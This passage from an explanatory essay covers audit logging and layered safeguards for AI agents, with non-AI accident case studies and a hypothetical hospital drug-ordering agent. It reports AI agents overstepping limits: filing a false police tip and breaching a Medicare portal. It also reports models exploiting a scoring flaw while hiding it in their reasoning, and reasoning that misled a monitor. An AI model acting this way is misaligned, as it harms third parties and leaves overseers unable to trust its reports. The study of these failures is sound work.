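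Anthropic had the rest of the evidence, which was the model's instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's statement that these forbade logins, purchases and personal data but did not rule out submitting forms. An outsider who hadn't seen the instructions might have assumed that the model had disobeyed a clear order. Because the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, some of the responsibility falls on whoever wrote them.

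The invoice firm should give the agent its own login at the bank, so that the bank's log shows whether the agent or the accountant made a payment.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought*, may not be the best record of a decision, although it appears to give the reason for it. It can look like the candid notes of Fujitsu's engineers, from which Fraser learned more than from any formal report.

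Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete such reasoning is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's incomplete explanations were on average longer than its complete ones, so a detailed explanation may still omit something that influenced the answer.

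In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a scoring flaw that let a model earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on over 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

If the same were true of the invoice agent, an email claiming that the finance director had already approved a payment could sway it, and in three out of four such cases the agent might mention only the invoice in its reasoning. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would not know to look for the email.

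Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether A is south of B and whether B is south of A. The small model GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to both questions, and justified each, in 13 per cent of pairs, compared with only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. METR also repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then nearly always revealed their use. Written reasoning is probably most informative when the model can't do the task without it. A remark about the finance director takes no working out, so its influence is among the easiest to leave unmentioned.

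These models are old by late 2026, but Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents found a related problem in much newer ones. One model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers then showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model. Paganini (2026) reports in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* that the copies read 79 per cent of it as real, compared with 1 per cent in the model's reasoning during the incident. Anthropic had first told the public that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew the claim and wrote that it should not have said so much about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

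Anthropic found that the reasoning also misled one of its newer monitors, which reads reasoning after the event. That monitor would have missed this incident because it concluded from the text that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Questioning the model afterwards was of limited use, because it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outsider would see its answers. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of one of its 2026 models is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

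The firm should keep the agent's reasoning if the developer provides it, though some developers give customers only a summary. The reasoning can help an investigator find the right email or file. The firm should store it in a separate field from the actions and mark it as the agent's own account, and nobody should use it alone to clear or blame anyone.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems. This category includes AI for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

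| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and major changes and monitor how it works in use |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must do the same with the logs under its control. It must also monitor the system and report serious incidents |

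Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period. Providers must also give authorities access to their logs on a reasoned request. A loan applicant rejected by the system can ask the deployer to explain the AI's part in the decision, but the Act gives her no general right to see the log, which puts her in a similar position to the subpostmasters.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the Act leaves open whether a log must include the model version, the retrieved data or a gate's refusals. It also doesn't require the provider and deployer to combine their logs. If the provider's log has the model version and the deployer's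 has the human override, an investigator needs both logs and a shared task number to match their entries.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. An amending law, in force since July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, the National Law Review reported. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, so the firm would need logs to protect itself and keep its accounts rather than to comply with the Act.

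ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging by AI systems, could supply the missing detail. It is meant to set common requirements and a shared way of describing events. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Until a final version is in use, two suppliers can both claim to log everything relevant but produce incompatible records.

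The US standards agency NIST published its guide to managing computer logs, SP 800-92, in 2006. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI, and may update or supplement the guide to cover events in a model's lifecycle, the origin of data, and evidence for investigations. NIST has set no deadlines.

### Records that nobody read

In the two best-documented cases from the summer of 2026, somebody had a record of what the AI agent had done, but the record made no difference for weeks. The first case is the false police tip. In the second, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

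| | Police tip, Philadelphia | Medicare portal, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company finds out | 28 September (72 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| The company tells the agency | 7 October (81 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| The agency reads the message | 7 October (81 days) | 11 September (84 days) |

The Philadelphia dates come from the police department's statement, as quoted by Hindustan Times. The Australian dates come from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had dated the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which gives the commonly quoted 84 days. That count mixes US and Australian dates.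 The agent got in on 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), and OpenAI sent its email on 9 September US time (10 September in Australia), so the count is 83 days by either calendar.

OpenAI found the Australian breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, then took another 29 days to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Its email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tips from the public. The Australian agency's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

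OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the weakness the agent had used was apparently there for others to find during those 83 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29. In Philadelphia, a spam filter prevented harm by blocking the tip. Otherwise, detectives could have spent up to 81 days on a witness who didn't exist, while Anthropic had a transcript on its servers that would have corrected them.

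The Australian agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, so a log kept for the common 90 days would have been deleted two days later. The EU's six-month period would have been long enough in both cases, but perhaps not for the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, which happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found the transcripts while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator.

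A reporting deadline would solve only part of this. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. If that deadline had run from discovery in these two cases, Philadelphia would have heard after 75 days instead of 81, and Australia after 57 instead of 83. Somebody has to read the records sooner to shorten the rest of the delay. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has meanwhile cut live web access for its internal evaluations, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone reading the records.

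### Privacy, volume and trade secrets

A full trail of the invoice agent's work would put bank details, emails and staff names in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop raised this conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the private information in them.

*Redaction* removes or replaces private details in a record. If the firm blacked out the account numbers, nobody could see that 9026 differed from 4417, the difference that explains the whole case. It would be better to replace each number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, and keep the list of codes elsewhere.

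Deleting details later is harder, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. The usual solution is to put only a hash of the private data in the chain and store the data separately, where the firm can delete it. A hash of an eight-digit account number gives little protection by itself, since a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within seconds and find the match. The firm therefore has to add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data.

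Audit records can be inexpensive to store even at high volume. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and each record is 50 kilobytes, a year of records comes to about 18 terabytes. Storing them costs about $365 a month at two US cents per gigabyte a month, which is roughly what cloud companies charge. Careless logging can make the total far higher, because an agent typically sends the model its whole history again at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2 kilobytes, saving the full history every time takes about 10 megabytes, instead of the 0.2 megabytes needed to save each new piece once.

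Reading the records costs much more. At two minutes each, a day's million records would keep over 4,000 people busy. Checking a random 1 per cent has only a 1 per cent chance of including any particular bad action, so sampling can measure common errors but will probably miss rare ones. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a Claude model may overlook the same things as the Claude models it is checking, so an outsider would want at least part of the search repeated without Claude.

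With *graded retention*, the firm keeps different parts of the record for different periods. It could keep the short entries, such as who paid what and which gate allowed it, for as long as its accounts, and full prompts and documents for a year. It could keep refusals, overrides and large payments longer, and should stop all deletion once somebody reports an incident. The drawback is that someone has to guess in advance which records will matter. A form that a small model submitted during a routine test would have looked unimportant enough to delete early.

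Developers raise the remaining objection, that their logs may reveal how they train and instruct their models, or weaknesses in other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds names and some details to avoid revealing such weaknesses. After the first three incidents became public, the US congressman Greg Casar asked the company for the logs. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released them. A week later Anthropic published one full transcript and announced that METR would have wide access to the others, including confidential information, for an initial eight weeks.

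That arrangement is close to *sealed storage*, in which the record is complete but only an agreed outsider may open it. A developer that also gives the outsider a daily hash of the log can't secretly change the contents before the log is opened. METR's access is an improvement on a company investigating itself, although Anthropic chose METR and agreed the terms after the incidents. Horizon's audit store was also sealed, but the Post Office decided when to open it. A supplier whose money went to 9026 needs a contract or a law that lets her have the record opened even if the firm objects.

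## How the patterns conflict, with a hospital example

A log that outsiders can open is one more part that can break, and so is every breaker, gate and backup. Perrow built an argument on this:

1. Every safety device adds parts to a system, and with them new ways for parts to affect one another.
2. Nobody can foresee all of these effects.
3. In a tightly coupled system, an unforeseen effect can become an accident before anyone has time to step in.

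An added safety device can therefore cause accidents that would not have happened without it.

The first premise holds for most devices. Adding one to a system of 100 parts creates 100 new pairs, any of which could interact unexpectedly. But some safety measures remove things instead. A pesticide plant that stores less poison needs no extra equipment and has less that can go wrong. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only that a device *can* cause accidents. Showing that added devices make complex systems no safer overall, as people often take Perrow to have done, would need a different kind of evidence.

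### A loose plate, a single sensor and a bad file

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. The regulator's advisers worried that fuel from a melted core might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction, so the designers added zirconium plates there. On 5 October 1966 a plate came loose, and the flowing sodium pressed it against the openings that fed coolant to the fuel. Two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. Operators shut the reactor down by hand after radiation alarms went off, and the containment held. Investigators needed more than a year to identify the piece of metal. According to Perrow, the plates did not appear on the plant's final drawings.

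Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at steep angles. MCAS could move the tail without any action by the pilots, and it could act again after they had corrected it. It relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. The revised version compares both sensors and acts only once per event. Boeing has always described MCAS as a handling aid, not as protection against stalls, so it is a slightly awkward example of a safety device.

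CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, which makes it hard for attackers to switch off but means that a crash takes down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file describing new kinds of attack. The file required the software to compare 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the memory holding them and crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they started, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Like Cloudflare the following year, CrowdStrike had sent the file everywhere at once because customers wanted fast protection.

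These cases establish Perrow's conclusion. At Fermi 1, a plate installed as a precaution against a melted core caused part of the core to melt. The cases support his second premise less well. An engineer who asked what MCAS would do if its sensor failed could have found the problem, and running CrowdStrike's file on one real computer would probably have exposed the flaw. Only the plate at Fermi 1 comes close to an interaction that nobody could have been expected to foresee, and even there better drawings would have helped.

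Three accidents also cannot show whether safety devices do more harm than good, because investigators cannot examine the accidents that the devices prevented. Suppose a device prevents 80 of the 100 accidents a fleet would otherwise have, and causes five new ones. The fleet then has 25 accidents instead of 100, but the device caused a fifth of them.

### Two replies to Perrow

High-reliability theory, the rival to Perrow's, grew out of research at Berkeley in the 1980s. The researchers studied organisations that had surprisingly few accidents for the risks they ran, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing. The theory's supporters reply to Perrow that people who watch for small oddities, and have permission to act on them, can catch an unforeseen effect before it does harm.

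The 737 MAX offers some support for this. The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. But their written report did not mention cutting the power, and the next crew never learned what had worked.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects parts of both theories. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators", and notes that Leveson is more confident that people can manage the same features of systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A later version, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and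 High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015), criticises narrow definitions and the confusion of reliability with safety. MCAS is a good example of that confusion, because the software reliably did what its specification required, which was unsafe whenever the sensor was wrong.

Leveson instead treats safety as a matter of control. Engineers list the *safety constraints*, the things that must never happen, and then design the machines, rules and staffing to enforce them. For MCAS, one constraint would be that the software may push the nose down only when the wing really is at a steep angle. For each command a controller can give, analysts ask what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* illustrates the difference with railways. In seven years of the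 late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died while coupling trains, and managers blamed the workers' mistakes. The death rate fell when the government banned coupling by hand.

This approach works well for MCAS and CrowdStrike, where somebody could have written down the constraint that the design violated. It helps less with Perrow's hardest cases. An analyst can easily write that nothing may block a reactor's coolant, but to enforce that constraint she has to know about the plates that could block it.

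### Where one pattern gets in another's way

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A circuit breaker stops a process and graceful degradation keeps it going, so a designer who uses both has to decide which takes priority. A hospital infusion pump stops when it detects air in the tube, because a large bubble in a vein can kill. If the pump is delivering an antibiotic, ten minutes without it does no harm. If it is delivering noradrenaline to maintain a patient's blood pressure, the drug wears off within minutes, and stopping may be more dangerous than a small bubble. The pump could use a different air threshold for each drug, but it would then depend on a list of drugs that could contain errors.

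Failing closed conflicts with availability. Many wards keep drugs in a locked cabinet that normally releases them only after a pharmacist has approved the order. Nobody can wait for that approval during a cardiac arrest, so the cabinets have an override. In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville could not find a sedative called Versed under the patient's name, so she used the override and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Removing the override would have prevented this death but might have caused others by delaying drugs in emergencies.

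A service that acts only if it can record the action depends on its log, and stops when the log's disk is full. Suppose the service and the log each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently. The service would be down for about 9 hours a year on its own, and about 17.5 hours if it also needs the log. If it carries on without the log, an attacker has a reason to fill the disk first, so that the attack goes unrecorded. Saving entries on the local machine until the log returns is a fair compromise, though anyone who controls that machine can alter them in the meantime.

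Extra layers can also make people less careful. Suppose a pharmacist working alone misses 5 per cent of dangerous orders, and the hospital adds software that misses 10 per cent. If she stays as careful as before and the two fail independently, only 0.5 per cent get through. But if she comes to trust the software and misses 60 per cent of the dangerous orders it passes, 6 per cent get through, which is more than when she worked alone.

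### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013 a teenage patient at UCSF, a hospital in San Francisco, took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, after the order had got past a doctor, a pharmacist, a robot, a nurse and a barcode scanner. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor there, interviewed the people involved and told the story in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). He told HealthExec that the hospital agreed to publicity because its managers thought the case might save lives elsewhere (*The Digital Doctor puts Healthcare’s Digitization on the Page*).

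The boy was 16 and had a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections and bowel trouble. He had come in for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took Septra, a common antibiotic, one tablet at a time. Each tablet contains 160 milligrams of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to state the dose.

According to Wachter's book, the junior doctor first ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram, which came to 193 milligrams for a boy of 38.6 kilograms. No tablet matched that dose. Hospital rules did not let the pharmacist round a dose by more than 5 per cent on his own, so he asked her to re-enter it as 160 milligrams. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that the order screen kept whichever unit the doctor had used last. She typed 160, and the software recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram. For the boy's weight, that came to 6,176 milligrams,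 or about 38½ tablets. The rounding rule was meant to keep doses accurate, but without it she would not have entered the dose a second time.

The software warned the doctor of an overdose, and she closed the warning. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a preview of one of the book's chapters, describes the alerts as a constant nuisance to her, because even regular Tylenol for a feverish child set one off.

A pharmacist had to approve every order before it could reach a nurse. The pharmacist handling this order got an alert too and closed it. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter described four pharmacists in a room the size of a camper van, with alerts appearing for medicine after medicine. The pharmacist had also just asked for 160, so he probably saw the number he expected.

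The order went to a $7 million robot that picks and packs tablets, which packed 38½. Before the hospital had robots, a technician would have poured the tablets out of a jar. Wachter thinks the technician would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. The robot is better at counting, but installing it removed a check that probably nobody had listed as a safeguard.

The nurse was filling in on a ward she didn't know. She found the dose strange, but a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, she didn't want to look foolish, and she expected the barcode scanner to show whether it was right. At that stage, the scanner checked that the patient got what the order specified. When she scanned one tablet, it showed that she needed 38 more.

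The boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the pills filled half a cup. He became anxious and mildly confused and felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours later, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and recovered, and the hospital fired nobody.

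After the two alerts, every step checked the tablets against the order, but none checked the order against what the boy took at home. The robot and the scanner worked perfectly, which is another example of Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. A high-reliability researcher would look first at the nurse, who had noticed the problem but didn't feel free to stop. Leveson's approach would start at the order screen, where a constraint on the dose could have blocked the order. The constraint is the better protection against this error because it doesn't depend on a newcomer's willingness to stop, though the nurse is the better protection against errors that nobody has anticipated.

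### A hundred and sixty thousand alerts a month

In a typical month, the hospital's software showed its doctors 30,000 alerts and its pharmacists 160,000, or over 5,000 a day for the pharmacists, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* This volume can cause *alert fatigue*, in which people get so many warnings, most of them unimportant, that they stop taking them in. The doctor and the pharmacist were therefore not necessarily careless.

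The bedside monitors were worse. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded 2,558,760 alarms in the hospital's five adult intensive care units, which had 77 beds, during the 31 days of March 2013. Most were silent messages, but there were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. The 12,671 included 168 true alarms for a dangerous fast rhythm, but 93 per cent of those episodes were too short to need treatment, which leaves about a dozen. The boy was not in any of these units, so their alarms played no part in his overdose.

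Wachter wants hospitals to remove any alert that people always dismiss, since each unnecessary one makes them less likely to read the next. This is sensible, but having fewer alerts can also leave a dangerous problem without a warning. BRINK's *Thwarting 'Alert Fatigue' in Healthcare* describes a hospital that had two serious safety events within months, one because staff overrode an important alert and the other because the software had no alert for the problem. A stronger warning isn't always enough. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a pharmacist who got a warning that a dose of the heart drug digoxin was above the daily maximum. Hospital policy required a call to the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and the patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

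*Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review DUR Alerts* counted 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in the last three months of 2024, an average of about 1,270 each. For 89.4 per cent of them, the pharmacist gave the reason by clicking "Clinician Reviewed", from which a later investigator could learn almost nothing.

### An ordering system with an AI agent

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to draft medication orders. The design below illustrates how the patterns could fit together, but it is not evidence that they would work on a real ward.

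| Layer | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Drafts an order from the doctor's request, but can't sign or send it | The model, the patient's medicine list and weight |
| Dose limit | An ordinary program refuses any dose above a fixed maximum | The pharmacy's table of maximum doses |
| Doctor | Reads the dose in both milligrams and tablets, and signs | The draft, the medicine list |
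| Pharmacist | Compares the order with what the patient took at home | The draft, the medicine list |
| Quantity stop | No robot or cabinet releases more than 12 tablets or vials for one dose until a person has looked | The number of items |
| Nurse | Asks what the patient usually takes before opening the order, and may refuse any dose | The patient's memory, the order |

The table has six layers, but the agent, the doctor and the pharmacist all depend on the same medicine list, and the doctor and pharmacist both read the agent's draft. If that list contains an error, the three count as little more than one layer. The dose limit and the quantity stop use other data and no AI. The nurse is partly independent, as long as she asks the question before seeing the answer.

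The dose limit is the circuit breaker. Doctors use up to about two tablets of this antibiotic at a time for a severe lung infection, so the pharmacy might set the limit at four tablets, or 640 milligrams. A limit set only per kilogram would miss errors in the patient's weight. The boy weighs 38.6 kilograms, or 85 pounds, and if someone entered 85 as his weight in kilograms, the calculated dose and the limit would both more than double. Small children would need lower fixed limits.

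A doctor can dismiss an alert but not the limit. If a patient needs more than the limit allows, the doctor has to call a senior pharmacist from outside the ward, who checks the written treatment plan before releasing the order. This works only if these calls are rare. If the hospital writes 10,000 orders a day and the limits trip on one in 10,000, the senior pharmacist gets one call a day and can look into it properly. If tighter limits trip on one in 100, she gets 100 calls a day and will soon approve them by habit, for the reasons explained earlier in the arithmetic of false alarms.

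A fixed dose limit doesn't suit some drugs, such as insulin, because a dose that is normal for one patient can kill another. *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2019) describes a near miss in which a doctor mistook "U-100", the strength of an insulin product, for a dose of 100 units. The pharmacy's software had no dose limit for insulin. A limit for such drugs would have to depend on the patient's previous doses, so the software would again need the medicine list.

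The patterns conflict immediately. When the limit program is down, ordinary orders wait, but each ward has a sealed emergency kit that doesn't depend on the program. The kit holds only a few doses of each drug, so its size is also a limit. When the AI is unavailable, doctors use a plain order form that has the same dose limit and requires them to choose the unit every time. If the network fails too, they use paper forms with the maximum doses printed on them. Doctors also write some orders without the AI every week, so that they keep the skills these fallbacks require.

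The log holds what an investigator of any agent would need, plus the date of every medicine list, each refusal by the limit program, and a written reason for each release. Requiring a written sentence instead of a click is practical when there is one release a day. If the log fails, the devices store their entries locally and the ward keeps working, but the agent stops drafting until the log is back, because the hospital can manage without the agent for an afternoon.

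### The old error and a new one

Suppose the doctor asks for 160, meaning milligrams, and the agent takes it as milligrams per kilogram. The draft order is for 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets. The doctor might notice the number of tablets, or she might sign the order. If she signs, the limit program refuses it because the dose is nearly ten times the maximum. If this antibiotic were missing from the table, the robot would stop at the twelfth tablet and call a person, as the technician once would have. The hospital could also let pharmacists round doses to the nearest whole tablet within a wider range, so that nobody has to enter the dose twice. That change removes a step and adds no parts, so Perrow would have little reason to object.

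The limit would probably also stop many misplaced decimal points. Gupta (2026) describes a two-year-old who died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate after a hospital missed a decimal point. But any design drawn up after an accident will stop that accident, so tracing these errors is a poor test of the design.

A better test is an error the designer did not anticipate. Apixaban prevents blood clots, but too much of it can cause serious bleeding. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* describes a patient who got double the right dose for two months because the medicine list still showed 5 milligrams after the dose had changed to 2.5. In the redesigned hospital, the agent copies 5 milligrams from the old list. The limit program passes it because 5 milligrams is a normal dose for many people. The doctor and the pharmacist see that the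 draft matches the list. The robot packs one tablet, which looks normal to the nurse, and the scanner confirms it. The patient may remember only "the small pill for my blood". None of the safeguards trips, and weeks later she starts to bleed.

The record would then show which list the agent had used and how old it was, so the hospital could find other patients with outdated lists. Preventing the error would require a different source of information, such as the records of the doctor who changed the dose. Outdated lists accounted for only two of roughly 500 incident reports in that study, though pharmacists could report only incidents that somebody had noticed.

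A dose limit on orders also cannot catch errors made after the order stage. AHRQ PSNet's *Looking Meds All Wrong Places* describes a correct order for 800 milligrams of the epilepsy drug phenytoin. A nurse misread it as 8,000, collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines, and gave a dose that killed the patient within minutes. The quantity stop might fail too if each machine counted separately, because the nurse could take 11 vials from two machines and 10 from the third. The machines would have to share one count for each patient.

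### Comparison with real trials

Recent studies mostly test AI that checks a clinician's work, not an agent that drafts the order. The largest is probably *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes in the background and interrupted only for serious concerns. Clinicians with the tool made 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, which supports interrupting rarely. However, the study found no statistically significant difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, also helped to run the study. Dahmke, Fiumefreddo and colleagues (2023) describe a Swiss hospital's rule-based system with a similar aim, which sends some alerts to a clinical pharmacist for review instead of straight to the doctor.

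Ong and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 91 prescribing errors planted in invented cases from 16 medical specialties. Pharmacists working with a model did better than pharmacists alone, but still found only about 61 per cent of the errors. A hospital that assumed this layer would miss only one error in ten would be far too optimistic, at least for errors this difficult.

Some products that their developers call intelligent do simple jobs. *Application of digital and intelligent intervention in medication errors of metformin* (2026) describes software that checks whether a patient due for a certain scan takes the diabetes drug metformin, and reminds the doctor what to do about it. An ordinary rule is enough for this, and the pharmacy can read and test it.

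Lambert (2022), an older paper relevant to the apixaban problem, reports on alerts that appeared when a doctor ordered a drug without a matching diagnosis in the patient's record. Wrong-drug orders that doctors then withdrew and replaced became less common over time, but wrong-patient orders did not change significantly. Asking for a reason can expose a drug that makes no sense for the patient, but not the wrong dose of the right drug.

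A hospital could learn more about its own agent by having it draft orders for a few months without anyone seeing or using them. Pharmacists would then check a sample of the drafts, and the orders doctors wrote without help for the same patients, against the patients' own accounts of what they take. They would count how often the agent and the doctor were both wrong about the same patient, because a doctor's signature won't stop those errors.
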